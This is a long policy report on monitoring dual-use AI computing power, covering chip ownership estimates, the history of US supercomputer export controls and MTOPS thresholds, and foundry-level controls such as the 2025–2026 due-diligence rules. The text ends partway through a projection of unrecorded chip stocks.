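# Monitoring and governing dual-use computing power held by many actors

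## Dual-use computing capacity and who holds it

Dual-use computing capacity is computing equipment that can serve both civilian and weapons-relevant purposes. Much of it is now chips that companies buy to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). The same chip, unmodified, can process customer-service questions in the morning and military calculations in the afternoon. Writers on the subject call this capacity "compute", and also use the word for the amount of calculation done with it.

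An authority that wants to keep compute out of weapons programmes, or at least know when it is used in them, has to find out who holds the equipment and what they use it for. Both are hard to learn because firms, governments and research institutions in many countries own some of it, and the owner of a machine is often not its user.

### Chips, clusters and units

A data-centre chip is a processor for machines that run day and night in large halls. The most important here are AI chips, which perform enormous numbers of simple calculations side by side. They include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. A cluster is a set of chips with fast connections between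 them, so they can work on one job. Clusters draw a lot of power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) calculates that 20,000 H100s need more than 25 megawatts, before networking and cooling.

A training run is the long calculation that produces an AI model. The cluster works through a large body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Using the finished model is called inference. A single answer takes little compute, but a popular product gives billions of them. Most developers do not own a cluster for either purpose. They buy a cloud service and send jobs over a network to another company's machines.

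Regulators and researchers measure computing power in a few units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is measured in total FLOP. Total processing performance (TPP), the score that US export controls assign to a chip, is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of those operations (the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles). An H100-equivalent expresses computing speed as a number of H100 chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public database, calculates it by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's.

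Suppose a firm has a cluster of 1,000 chips, each able to perform 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which is about the rated speed of an H100. Each chip has a TPP of 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, and the cluster's aggregate TPP is 16 million. Weighting by bit length keeps the score the same for 8-bit operations, which the chip performs twice as fast (2,000 × 8). The cluster equals about 1,000 H100-equivalents. If the firm had bought 1,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips instead, it would have about 2,300, since each performs about 2.3 times as many operations a second. At full speed, the H100-class cluster performs 10¹⁵ × 1,000 × 86,400, or about 8.6 × 10²², FLOP in a day. Real jobs achieve less because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

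### Weapons-relevant work

Physics simulation is the oldest link between large computers and weapons. States with nuclear weapons use supercomputers to study how warheads behave without detonating them, and engineers simulate airflow around aircraft and missiles with methods that carmakers also use. Military AI includes models that sort satellite images, steer drones or help staff officers plan. Biological modelling predicts the structure and behaviour of molecules. It mostly serves medicine, but Sastry and colleagues list the design of new pathogens among the gravest possible misuses of AI. They also list sophisticated computer viruses. In cyber operations, the same search for software flaws helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them.

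These activities need very different amounts of compute, and partly different kinds. Physics codes often calculate with 64-bit numbers, whereas AI can use 16-bit or 8-bit ones, so a site's size in H100-equivalents is a poor guide to its value for simulation. Biological models can be small. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, AlphaFold 2, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of GPT-4's total. The imaginary cluster of 1,000 chips could do that training in little more than a day at full speed. An authority that watches only the largest training runs will overlook some of the work it cares about.

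### The parties between a chip and a job

Many parties handle a chip before it is used, several more may stand between its owner and the person whose computing job it runs, and each has different information.

| Party | Role | What it can normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Draws up the chip and usually sells it | Numbers sold and the first buyer |
| Factory | Makes the chip to the designer's plan | The design, the quantity and the firm that ordered it |
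| Server maker | Builds chips into complete machines | Which chips went into which machine, and the delivery address |
| Distributor | Resells machines | Its own buyer and whatever that buyer tells it |
| Owner | Pays for the machines, often with partners or lenders | What it has, where it stands and who rents it |
| Colocation landlord | Rents space, power and cooling to a tenant who owns the machines | The tenant's name and power draw |
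| Cloud operator | Rents out time on the chips | The account holder, the chips in use, the hours and the network traffic |
| Customer | Runs its own jobs or resells the capacity | Its own jobs and its own clients |
| Customer's customer | Has the job that the chips carry out | Its own purpose |

Actors at the top of this chain know the most about the hardware, and those at the bottom know the most about what it is used for. One company can fill several roles. Google, for example, designs chips, owns them, runs a cloud and trains models. When separate companies fill these roles, information can be lost at each handover.

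A chip vendor's sales records may not show who ends up owning the chips or in which country. Vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which Epoch AI notes can be a server assembler rather than the company that will use the chips. Servers are also often assembled in another country. Taiwan supplied 36% of US server imports in the first half of 2026 and Mexico 34.5%, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter to the United States*.

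Computing capacity can change hands by contract without the machines moving. Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies and re-rents them to its own customers, so the chips' owners may know that Microsoft rents them but not who uses them. A site may also have several owners, because a data centre developer or a group of investors can hold part of it through a joint venture.

Apart from the user, the cloud operator can see the most about how a cluster is used. According to Heim and colleagues, it knows how many chips of each type a customer uses, when the customer uses them and how much internet traffic passes through the cluster. It can infer a little about the job from this, because a cluster that serves the public needs constant traffic, while one that trains a model mostly reads data from local storage. But these measures may not distinguish a cluster that trains a model for a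 hospital from one that trains a model for an army.

Governments face a similar split between presence and control. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers with 137 elements and records where firms are headquartered and where the activity takes place. Swiss companies have links to nine positions in the chain, but only one recorded activity takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position through its firms and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov point out that neither a headquarters nor a factory by itself gives a government control. A state that can inspect a building may have no power over the company that owns the chips inside, and the company's home state may have no right to enter the building.

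### Owners, users and countries

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the AI compute it tracks, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of 500 systems by researchers from Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that ownership shifted from governments and universities to companies between 2019 and 2025.

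The users of AI chips are a different set of organisations from the owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity used by five leading developers in December 2025, in H100-equivalents: 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. The ranges are wide. DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million, because outsiders can only guess how Google divides its chips between its laboratory, cloud customers and other products.

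Together the five come to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip companies had sold roughly 20 million by then, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). So the best-known AI developers probably used less than half. Epoch does not fully break down the rest, but suggests it goes to smaller developers of language models, companies that run freely downloadable models, social media recommendation systems, and work in biology and robotics.

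Who uses a data centre can also change much faster than who owns it. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor SpaceXAI. A list of owners would not show that change.

The United States has received 72% of AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs and production records. The American share has been rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that restates the same data by year, puts it at 60% to 63% from 2022 to 2024 and 78% in the first half of 2026. Counting chips instead of compute would nearly double China's apparent share, to 18%, because the chips it received were weaker. China's share is lower in the ownership data, at 5%, because that figure covers chips Chinese companies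 bought rather than chips that ended up in the country, and because the periods differ.

All these figures are estimates, built from company accounts, analysts' reports and trade records, and they have gaps that matter for an authority interested in weapons:

- The ownership data put a significant minority of compute under "Other" and do not record where the chips are.
- They leave out smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate for China through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of the country's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.
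- They credit rented compute to the landlord. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that foreign cloud rental supplies two-fifths of the AI compute that China uses.
- Customs categories are coarse. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the codes in most trade data mix AI equipment with other goods, such as laptops.

China is the most closely studied case outside the United States, but its total computing power is still in dispute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the question unanswered and tries to answer it both by counting chips from every source and by working back from what the country's models must need. Nobody has put comparable effort into estimating the holdings of mid-sized cloud companies, for example.

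### Concentrated shares, scattered holders

Even if five hyperscalers hold 71% of computing capacity, an authority that dealt only with them would leave a large amount uncovered. If the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the other 29% came to about 5.8 million, more than Google's whole fleet. Epoch estimates that 1 million is enough to carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4 at the same time.

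That remainder has grown even though its share has shrunk. Epoch estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, which puts it near 6.7 million at the end of 2024. The stock was smaller in early 2024, so the 37% that lay outside the hyperscalers then was less than 2.5 million. The amount in other hands therefore more than doubled in under two years. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months.

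The insurer Allianz Trade, in figures reported by The Asset, counts 5,427 operational data centres in the United States, 45% of the world's, which implies about 12,000 worldwide. Many of these contain few AI chips or none. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. The capacity owned by the five hyperscalers is also spread across a great many customers, some of whom have customers of their own, because all five except Meta are major cloud companies. About half of Google's machine-learning capacity, for example, goes to its cloud business.

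### The case for governing through compute

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from universities, policy institutes and OpenAI, made what has become the standard case for governing AI through this equipment, though they do not all endorse every proposal in the paper. Their argument starts from the importance of compute. The amount used to train notable models doubled about every six months for over a decade, a 350-million-fold increase in 13 years, and models improved predictably as it grew. Building the most capable models takes a great deal of compute, so an authority that can see and control large amounts of it can see and influence who builds them.

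The other half of the argument is that compute is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. It is detectable, because thousands of chips need a large building and a lot of power. It is excludable, because the holder of a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and rate their speed, which lets lawmakers base legal duties on a compute threshold. Finally, only a few firms make advanced chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for them, and it depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Sastry and colleagues compare compute to uranium, another physical input that states track because knowledge of how to use it is so hard to contain.

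They acknowledge that finding a data centre does not reveal what runs in it, and that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute a given ability requires. They also recommend that governments leave small-scale AI compute and all non-AI compute alone, to protect privacy and ordinary business. That is sensible for a policy about the most advanced AI models, but it fits weapons-relevant work badly, because physics simulation is mostly non-AI compute and a biological model the size of AlphaFold 2 is small by industry standards. The 2024 case therefore covers only part of the dual-use problem, even if it is entirely correct.

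Dispersion weakens two of its assumptions. The first is that few companies make chips. This is still true of manufacturing, where TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. It is less true of design, now that Amazon and Google sell or rent out their own chips and Huawei and other Chinese firms are building a separate supply.

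The other assumption is that the sites are large and visible. This holds for a cluster that trains a leading model, unless developers learn to spread the work over many sites, but not for the 1,000-chip cluster in the earlier example. At the power rating that Sastry and colleagues use, the smaller cluster draws about 1.3 megawatts before cooling, roughly a hundredth of what the largest class of data centre consumes. It could sit in a rented hall alongside other tenants' machines.

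## How supercomputer export controls fared as computing power spread

From the 1980s to 2006, the United States tried to keep fast computers out of foreign weapons programmes by requiring an export licence for machines above a set speed. This licensing rule is the closest precedent for today's controls on AI chips, and it was in force as fast computers stopped being rare.

Supercomputer exports were fairly simple to control at first. Only a few supercomputers existed, and American firms made almost all of them, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress. In 1984 the United States agreed with Japan, the other main producer, to coordinate sales to third countries. Sales to the Soviet bloc already needed the approval of CoCom, a committee of Western states whose members could block one another's exports. CoCom dissolved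 in 1994. Under its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, each state makes its own licensing decisions, so one member can sell what another has refused to sell.

### The MTOPS score and the country tiers

In 1991 the US Commerce Department began rating computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) sets out the calculation. The exporter multiplied the number of operations a processor could complete each second by 1/3 + b/96, where b is the number of bits in each operand. A 64-bit operation therefore counted in full and a 32-bit operation as two-thirds. (Today's TPP also weights speed by bit length.) In a machine with several processors, the fastest counted in full and the others at a discount. For example, four processors of 1,000 MTOPS each, sharing one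 memory, scored 1,000 + 3 × 750 = 3,250 MTOPS.

The speed that needed a licence depended on the destination. In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers:

- Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences.
- Tier 2, which included Latin America and much of Asia and Africa, needed them above 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3 had 50 countries, among them China, Russia, India and Israel. The limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military or weapons-related ones.
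- Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy practically nothing.

In tier 3, the exporter had to decide whether a buyer was civilian. A company could ship a 5,000-MTOPS machine to a Russian institute without asking anyone, as long as it believed the institute did no military work.

### Sales to Russian weapons laboratories

US computers soon reached two laboratories that design Russia's nuclear warheads. In September 1996 Silicon Graphics, a Californian manufacturer, sent four machines worth $650,000 to Chelyabinsk-70 without a licence, according to the Arms Control Association. Silicon Graphics (1997) said it had understood that the machines were for environmental research. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* reported that at about the same time the White House refused IBM and Hewlett-Packard licences for similar sales to the same laboratory.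 An IBM subsidiary did supply the other laboratory, Arzamas-16 in the town of Sarov. McLoughlin and Fergusson put that sale at 16 computers.

The control system did not uncover these sales. *Export Controls*, April 1997 testimony by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reports that manufacturers had applied for licences. The Commerce Department wanted to know more about the intended use and eventually returned the applications without a decision. American and Russian newspapers then reported that Russia had obtained American machines from other sources, and officials of Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy said they would use them to maintain the nuclear stockpile.

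The buyers' line of work was also known. Arzamas-16's head of computational mathematics co-wrote a chapter on whether such computers could be controlled (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), which the US National Academies published in *High-Performance Computing*.

The penalties came late. In July 1998 a judge fined the IBM subsidiary $8.5 million, and the Commerce Department added $171,000 and a suspended two-year export ban, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports to Russian* (1998). Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty to two felonies in 2003, more than six years after its shipment, and agreed to pay $1 million in criminal fines and $182,000 in civil fines, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced. A Texas company also paid $40,000 for sending computers to Arzamas-16 from Germany, according to *Fines Assessed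 for Illegal Transshipment of Computers to Russia* (2002). The US government demanded the IBM machines back, but after two years of talks Russia moved them to a new commercial computing centre, also in Sarov.

### Advance notice and visits

Congress responded in November 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If the Commerce, Defense, Energy or State Department or the arms control agency objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The Commerce Department also had to check each of these computers in person after delivery. The U.S. Code reproduces both requirements.

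The national security adviser, Samuel Berger, had warned that the new controls would cause a bureaucratic logjam. In response, the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* estimated from the Commerce Department's own figures that only about two exports a week would qualify. But 938 notices arrived between February 1998 and March 1999, about 16 a week.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) traces what happened to 938 notices of planned computer exports. The agencies let 828 exports go ahead without a licence and objected to 101, mostly because they suspected military or weapons-related work. The other nine notices were incomplete. Of the 101, the Commerce Department approved 16, refused 6 and returned 79 without a decision, which in effect blocked the sales. Some exporters then sold the customer a computer just slow enough to need no licence. Nine of the objections concerned buyers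 that had already received fast computers without a licence. GAO took this as a sign that the notices worked, and it is fair evidence that exporters had been poor judges of their customers.

The visits yielded less. Exporters shipped 390 computers in the first year, and officials had checked 104 of them, or 27%:

| Destination | Computers shipped | Computers visited |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
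| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| Fifteen other countries | 55 | 20 |
| Total | 390 | 104 |

China allowed no visits until June 1998, and then only under an arrangement for which most of the new shipments did not qualify, because the exporters had not obtained a Chinese end-user certificate. All 104 completed visits had favourable results. One unfinished check found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user.

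Inspectors could establish where a computer was far more easily than what it was used for. They were instructed to record the serial number and any upgrades, ask who had remote access, and look for signs of military ownership or of security too strict for a commercial site. A laboratory with a plausible civilian project could pass all of these checks. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) concluded that such visits gave only limited assurance about dual-use goods of any kind. The Arms Control Association noted in its summary of the report that inspectors often did not know the licence conditions. They made 428 visits in three years, during which nearly 7,700 approved shipments went to countries of concern.

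The programme looked even odder as computers got faster. By January 2002 it had a backlog of about 700 visits, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, including visits to computers that the government no longer considered worth controlling.

### The controllability test

The government commissioned two studies from Stanford University on whether export controls based on computer speed could work at all. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) name three conditions for such controls to work: some important military problem must require a fast computer, a country of concern must have the skill to work on that problem, and the computers must have features that make control practical.

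The third condition sets a minimum for any threshold. If a buyer can reach 5,000 MTOPS with parts that thousands of shops sell, a licence requirement at 3,000 burdens exporters without stopping anyone. The first condition sets a maximum, because a threshold above the speed that weapons work needs would let buyers get adequate machines without a licence. A control is useful only while the minimum is below the maximum, and the minimum rises whenever manufacturers release a faster product.

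In *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) tried to identify the lowest computer performance level at which export controls were still workable. They judged that controlling computers below 7,000 MTOPS would be too costly and increasingly ineffective, and the government adopted that threshold for civilian buyers in 1996. GAO objected in *Export Controls* (1998) that the study lacked evidence that such computers were uncontrollable and had not examined what countries of concern could do with them.

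The ceiling was just as uncertain. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a report that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter aircraft, on a supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. Simulating a nuclear explosion also requires data from real tests, which few countries have. For the 1998 study, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer asked US security agencies which countries could use fast computers for which military purposes, but got few answers. They concluded that hardware controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past".

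### Clusters of ordinary processors

Clusters raised the floor fastest. Researchers found that they could link ordinary computers using free software and network equipment that anyone could buy, and have each computer work on part of one problem. Under the MTOPS formula, a machine sold with 100 processors of 1,000 MTOPS each, separate memories and fast links would have scored 59,650. A buyer who ordered 100 single-processor computers and linked them after delivery stayed under every speed limit in tier 3.

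GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS by May 1999. The licence threshold for exports to tier 3 countries was 28,000 MTOPS in late 2000. The report cited an analysis by Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, which found that linking the computers added only 10% to 30% to their cost. GAO called the whole control system ineffective, and its report included a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country.

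Clusters had limits. They ran at best about a third as well as the leading purpose-built parallel machines, and officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said that operating one was harder than building it. Some problems cannot be split into parts for separate computers to solve at the same time. GAO heard that only about 300 of the specialised machines for such problems were sold each year, which would have made them much easier to control.

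Meanwhile the government kept raising the threshold. McLoughlin and Fergusson give the sequence:

| Date | Speed above which a civilian buyer in China or Russia needed a licence (MTOPS) | Multiple of the 1992 level |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 1 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 8 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 36 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 63 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 103 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 144 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 436 |
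| March 2002 | 190,000 | 974 |

The limit doubled about once a year for a decade. The separate, lower limit for military buyers in tier 3 ended in August 2000.

Officials set these numbers by asking manufacturers what they were about to sell. They chose 28,000 because the industry expected an eight-processor computer of 26,000 MTOPS to be common by early 2001. The 190,000 figure matched a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, but that forecast was wrong. When GAO later surveyed ten companies, only one had such a server, according to IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions*.

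GAO made two complaints that are in tension. The first was that each increase in the limit lacked a security assessment. The President's report of August 2000 discussed 22 military uses of computers up to the new limit, though the 1998 study had listed 172. The second was that the limit barely mattered, since clusters had passed it. If the second complaint is right, a better assessment would have shown what the United States was losing but not how to prevent it.

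GAO also collected a dozen ideas for repairing or replacing the system, but most did not address clusters. It was too late to control network equipment, because factories worldwide made it cheaply. Attaching a monitoring device to each exported computer would have required the buyer's cooperation. Officials said the buyer could tamper with the device, and that even an intact one could not show what the computer was being used for.

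President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls, but the 1997 law required him to keep them. The House of Representatives rejected a repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207.

### Adjusted peak performance

In April 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance (APP), which the Wassenaar states had agreed on the previous December. Only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more count towards APP. The exporter multiplies each processor's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by a weight and adds up the results. The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for any other kind. With the threshold at 0.75, a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion operations a second, and a non-vector machine above 2.5 trillion.

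The weights narrowed the controls to focus on vector machines, which were still controllable because buyers could not assemble them from ordinary parts. American officials also considered these machines more valuable for military work. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that the new limit took account of clusters that China had already built from commodity parts. Exporters did not have to count processors joined by a local network. The Bureau expected licence applications for fast computers to fall by about 90% over six months, which meant six fewer applications. Before the 1996 changes, the government had issued 395 computer licences in a single year.

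### How AI chips differ

The chips that train large AI models are harder to replace with ordinary parts than the supercomputers of 2000 were. TSMC still dominates their manufacture, and only a few firms make the fast memory they use. A large training run also needs specialized links between chips, because thousands of them exchange results continually, although new methods are reducing that need. A buyer who substitutes ordinary processors needs much more electricity and time. What a buyer can build from ordinary parts therefore falls further short of the best equipment than it did for supercomputers, which leaves a wider range in which a control threshold could be effective.

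The conditions of 2000 largely persist for physics simulation. The China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons, has been on the US export blacklist since 1997. But Intel server processors and Nvidia gaming cards are sold openly, and the academy has used both, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis of the academy's own papers, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nuclear Lab Uses Intel, Nvidia Chips Despite Ban*.

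As AI chips get faster, a fixed speed threshold for export controls that now covers only the fastest chips will eventually cover ordinary ones. The government will then have to require licenses for everyday trade or raise the threshold, and in the 1990s it raised the threshold every time.

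## Control at the chip factory

An authority that counts AI chips at the factory deals with a handful of companies, whereas after sale it has to follow the chips through thousands of owners. The companies are few because an advanced AI chip needs three things that few plants can produce: a processor, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the packaging that joins the two. A foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) cuts the processor from a logic wafer, a disc of silicon that carries many copies of the circuit. HBM is a stack of memory chips that can exchange data with the processor very quickly.

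TSMC still has almost 90% of leading-edge chip manufacturing capacity, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report by the American think tank IFP. SK Hynix and Micron hold close to 80% of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) market, and Samsung has most of the rest. Almost all the leading American AI chips, including Google's and Amazon's, also depend on one TSMC packaging process.

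### From design file to finished chip

Each step in making an AI accelerator, as engineers call the finished product, could give an authority a different record:

1. The designer sends the foundry a file that describes the circuit. The foundry learns who is ordering, how large the processor will be and which manufacturing process it needs.
2. The foundry prints the circuit on wafers. It knows how many wafers it started and how many usable processors they yielded.
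3. A memory maker supplies the HBM. Its sales records show how many stacks each buyer took.
4. A packaging plant mounts the processors and memory on a shared base. It can count the finished accelerators and estimate the number of transistors in each.
5. A test plant separates working accelerators from faulty ones. It can record a serial number for each, which a chip registry could then follow.

These records can be checked against one another. IFP calculates that the memory in 100,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips would supply about 75,000 of its newer B200s. An authority that knew Nvidia's memory purchases and product mix could estimate how many accelerators to expect and ask about any that were missing.

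Counting wafers is a poor way to measure AI chip production, because the same production lines make processors for phones and laptops. IFP cites a forecast that AI will take about 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026. Counting packages that contain HBM would give a much closer estimate of the number of AI accelerators, but it would still miss gaming cards and most server processors, which don't use HBM. China's nuclear weapons laboratory has used both.

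Booking records are also useful during the current shortage, because customers reserve capacity far ahead. Nvidia reportedly reserved 800,000 to 850,000 packaging wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's projected total. An authority with access to the bookings could estimate the next year's output before the chips were made.

### The foundry due-diligence rule

The United States uses foundries mainly to screen chip designers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a foundry due-diligence rule in January 2025 and amended it in November 2026. The rule is meant to stop a company from ordering a controlled AI chip while describing it as a weaker one.

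Foundries had struggled to detect chips that exceed the performance limit. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's design file, and the file may not reveal the chip's performance anyway. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of products with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limit. The rule therefore relies on facts that manufacturers can check themselves.

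It starts from a presumption. When a foundry or packager exports a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, the law treats it as a controlled data-centre chip. As first issued, the rule gave three ways to rebut this:

- The designer is on a government list of approved designers, or meets the conditions for "authorised" status.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5, which includes China and Russia), and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
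- A packaging company on a second government list, which began with 24 names, gives the same attestation.

For products without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The count is the area of each processor multiplied by the number of transistors the process fits into a square millimetre, added up over the whole package. If the process fits 100 million, a processor of 250 square millimetres counts as 25 billion, which is under the limit, but a package with two of them counts as 50 billion. A foundry that ships bare processors to another company's packaging plant cannot know how many processors each package will hold, so the rule accepts an attestation only from a trusted company that does the packaging.

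The November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), mostly concerns data centres, but it also closed the two attestation routes to designers from certain countries. National Law Review (2026) lists these as the D:5 countries, two other groups that BIS considers risky, and Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule covers designers that are located in these countries or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, so it applies to a Chinese-owned design company even if its offices are in Taiwan.

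The designer's headquarters now largely decides what a foundry may do:

- A designer headquartered in Taiwan, or in one of the partner countries on two other BIS lists, can be authorised if it has no parent in a D:5 country and agrees to supply information for the foundry's reports. It can also still use the attestation routes.
- A Malaysian designer cannot be authorised and cannot use an attestation. It has to apply for a place on the approved list.
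- A Chinese designer is not eligible for either status. Its foundry needs a licence, apparently even for a phone chip with far fewer than 30 billion transistors.

The November rule also requires a licence for any controlled data-centre chip whose designer is neither approved nor authorised, whatever the chip's destination. This affects some friendly countries too. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, points out that Israeli designers cannot be authorised, so they face immediate disruption unless they are already approved.

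BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) lets qualifying designers keep their authorised status without further vetting until 31 December 2026. After that, only designers that have applied for approval count as authorised, and only for 180 days.

The rule gives the government much less than a full count of new chips. Foundries report every quarter on the controlled chips they make for authorised designers, with product names and quantities. They do not have to report on chips they make for approved designers, and the first approved list included Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Broadcom and Google's parent, Alphabet. The quarterly reports leave out the companies that design most of the world's AI chips. BIS has said it may require reports on approved designers that raise security concerns, but a complete count would need reports on all of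 them.

### Google, Amazon and AMD

The factories that make Nvidia's chips increasingly make other designs too. Google orders its chips from TSMC through Broadcom, which Epoch AI estimates shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65% more than in the second. Their total computing power grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips are more powerful. A register that recorded only the number of chips would have understated the growth in computing power.

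Amazon's and AMD's total output is less clear. Amazon reported in February 2026 that customers would have committed to nearly all of its Trainium3 chips by the middle of the year, which shows demand but not quantity. For AMD, ChinaTalk repeats an Epoch estimate that covers only Chinese purchases of the MI308X, which total 32,500 chips, equal to about 21,500 H100s. AMD's MI325X is much more powerful than the MI308X. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists its TPP as 20,919, against 15,832 for the H100.

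This variety complicates the measurement of computing power more than it weakens control at the factory. TSMC makes Trainium3, the MI325X and Google's latest chips, so an authority with TSMC's records would see them regardless of who designed them. To convert chip counts into computing power, the authority would need the specifications of every chip model. It would also have to record both Broadcom and Google for a Google chip.

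### Chinese output

Chinese production is a bigger problem for a factory count, because much of it can take place in plants that report to no foreign government. ChinaTalk added up the chips that Huawei and nine other Chinese companies had supplied by about spring 2026:

| Company | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 701,000 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
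| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Five others | 195,000 | 36,700 |
| Total | 2,445,000 | about 904,000 |

The 90% range for the total is wide, from 560,000 to 1.1 million, mainly because the conversion to H100-equivalents is uncertain, especially for Huawei. ChinaTalk also doubts that the chips perform as well as their makers promise. It left out a few small companies that have shipped at least 10,000 chips each, because they publish no specifications. The top of the range is a little over half of what Broadcom shipped for Google in a single quarter.

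Memory is one of the limits on Chinese output of accelerators. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron had sold out their HBM for 2026, and Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of demand for memory. Chinese buyers also face US export controls, which have covered certain HBM since December 2024. In January 2025 BIS tightened its restrictions on Chinese plants that could make the underlying memory chips. Chinese accelerator makers therefore rely largely on existing stocks, smuggling and domestic memory.

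How much this has reduced their output is uncertain. IFP estimates that a million imported H200s would provide about four times the computing power that China could manufacture in 2026. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so this implies domestic output of about 250,000 H100-equivalents that year. By ChinaTalk's figures, Huawei alone had averaged roughly 300,000 a year since early 2024, so either production was falling or at least one estimate is wrong.

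### How an unrecorded stock grows

Suppose a reporting scheme had begun at the start of 2026, and a fixed share of new chips came from makers outside it. By Epoch's figures, the world's stock tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100-equivalents, which implies sales of about 13.3 million that year. If sales kept growing at Epoch's estimated rate of about 2.5 times a year, they would be 33 million in 2026, 83 million in 2027 and 208 million in 2028, or about 325 million over three years.

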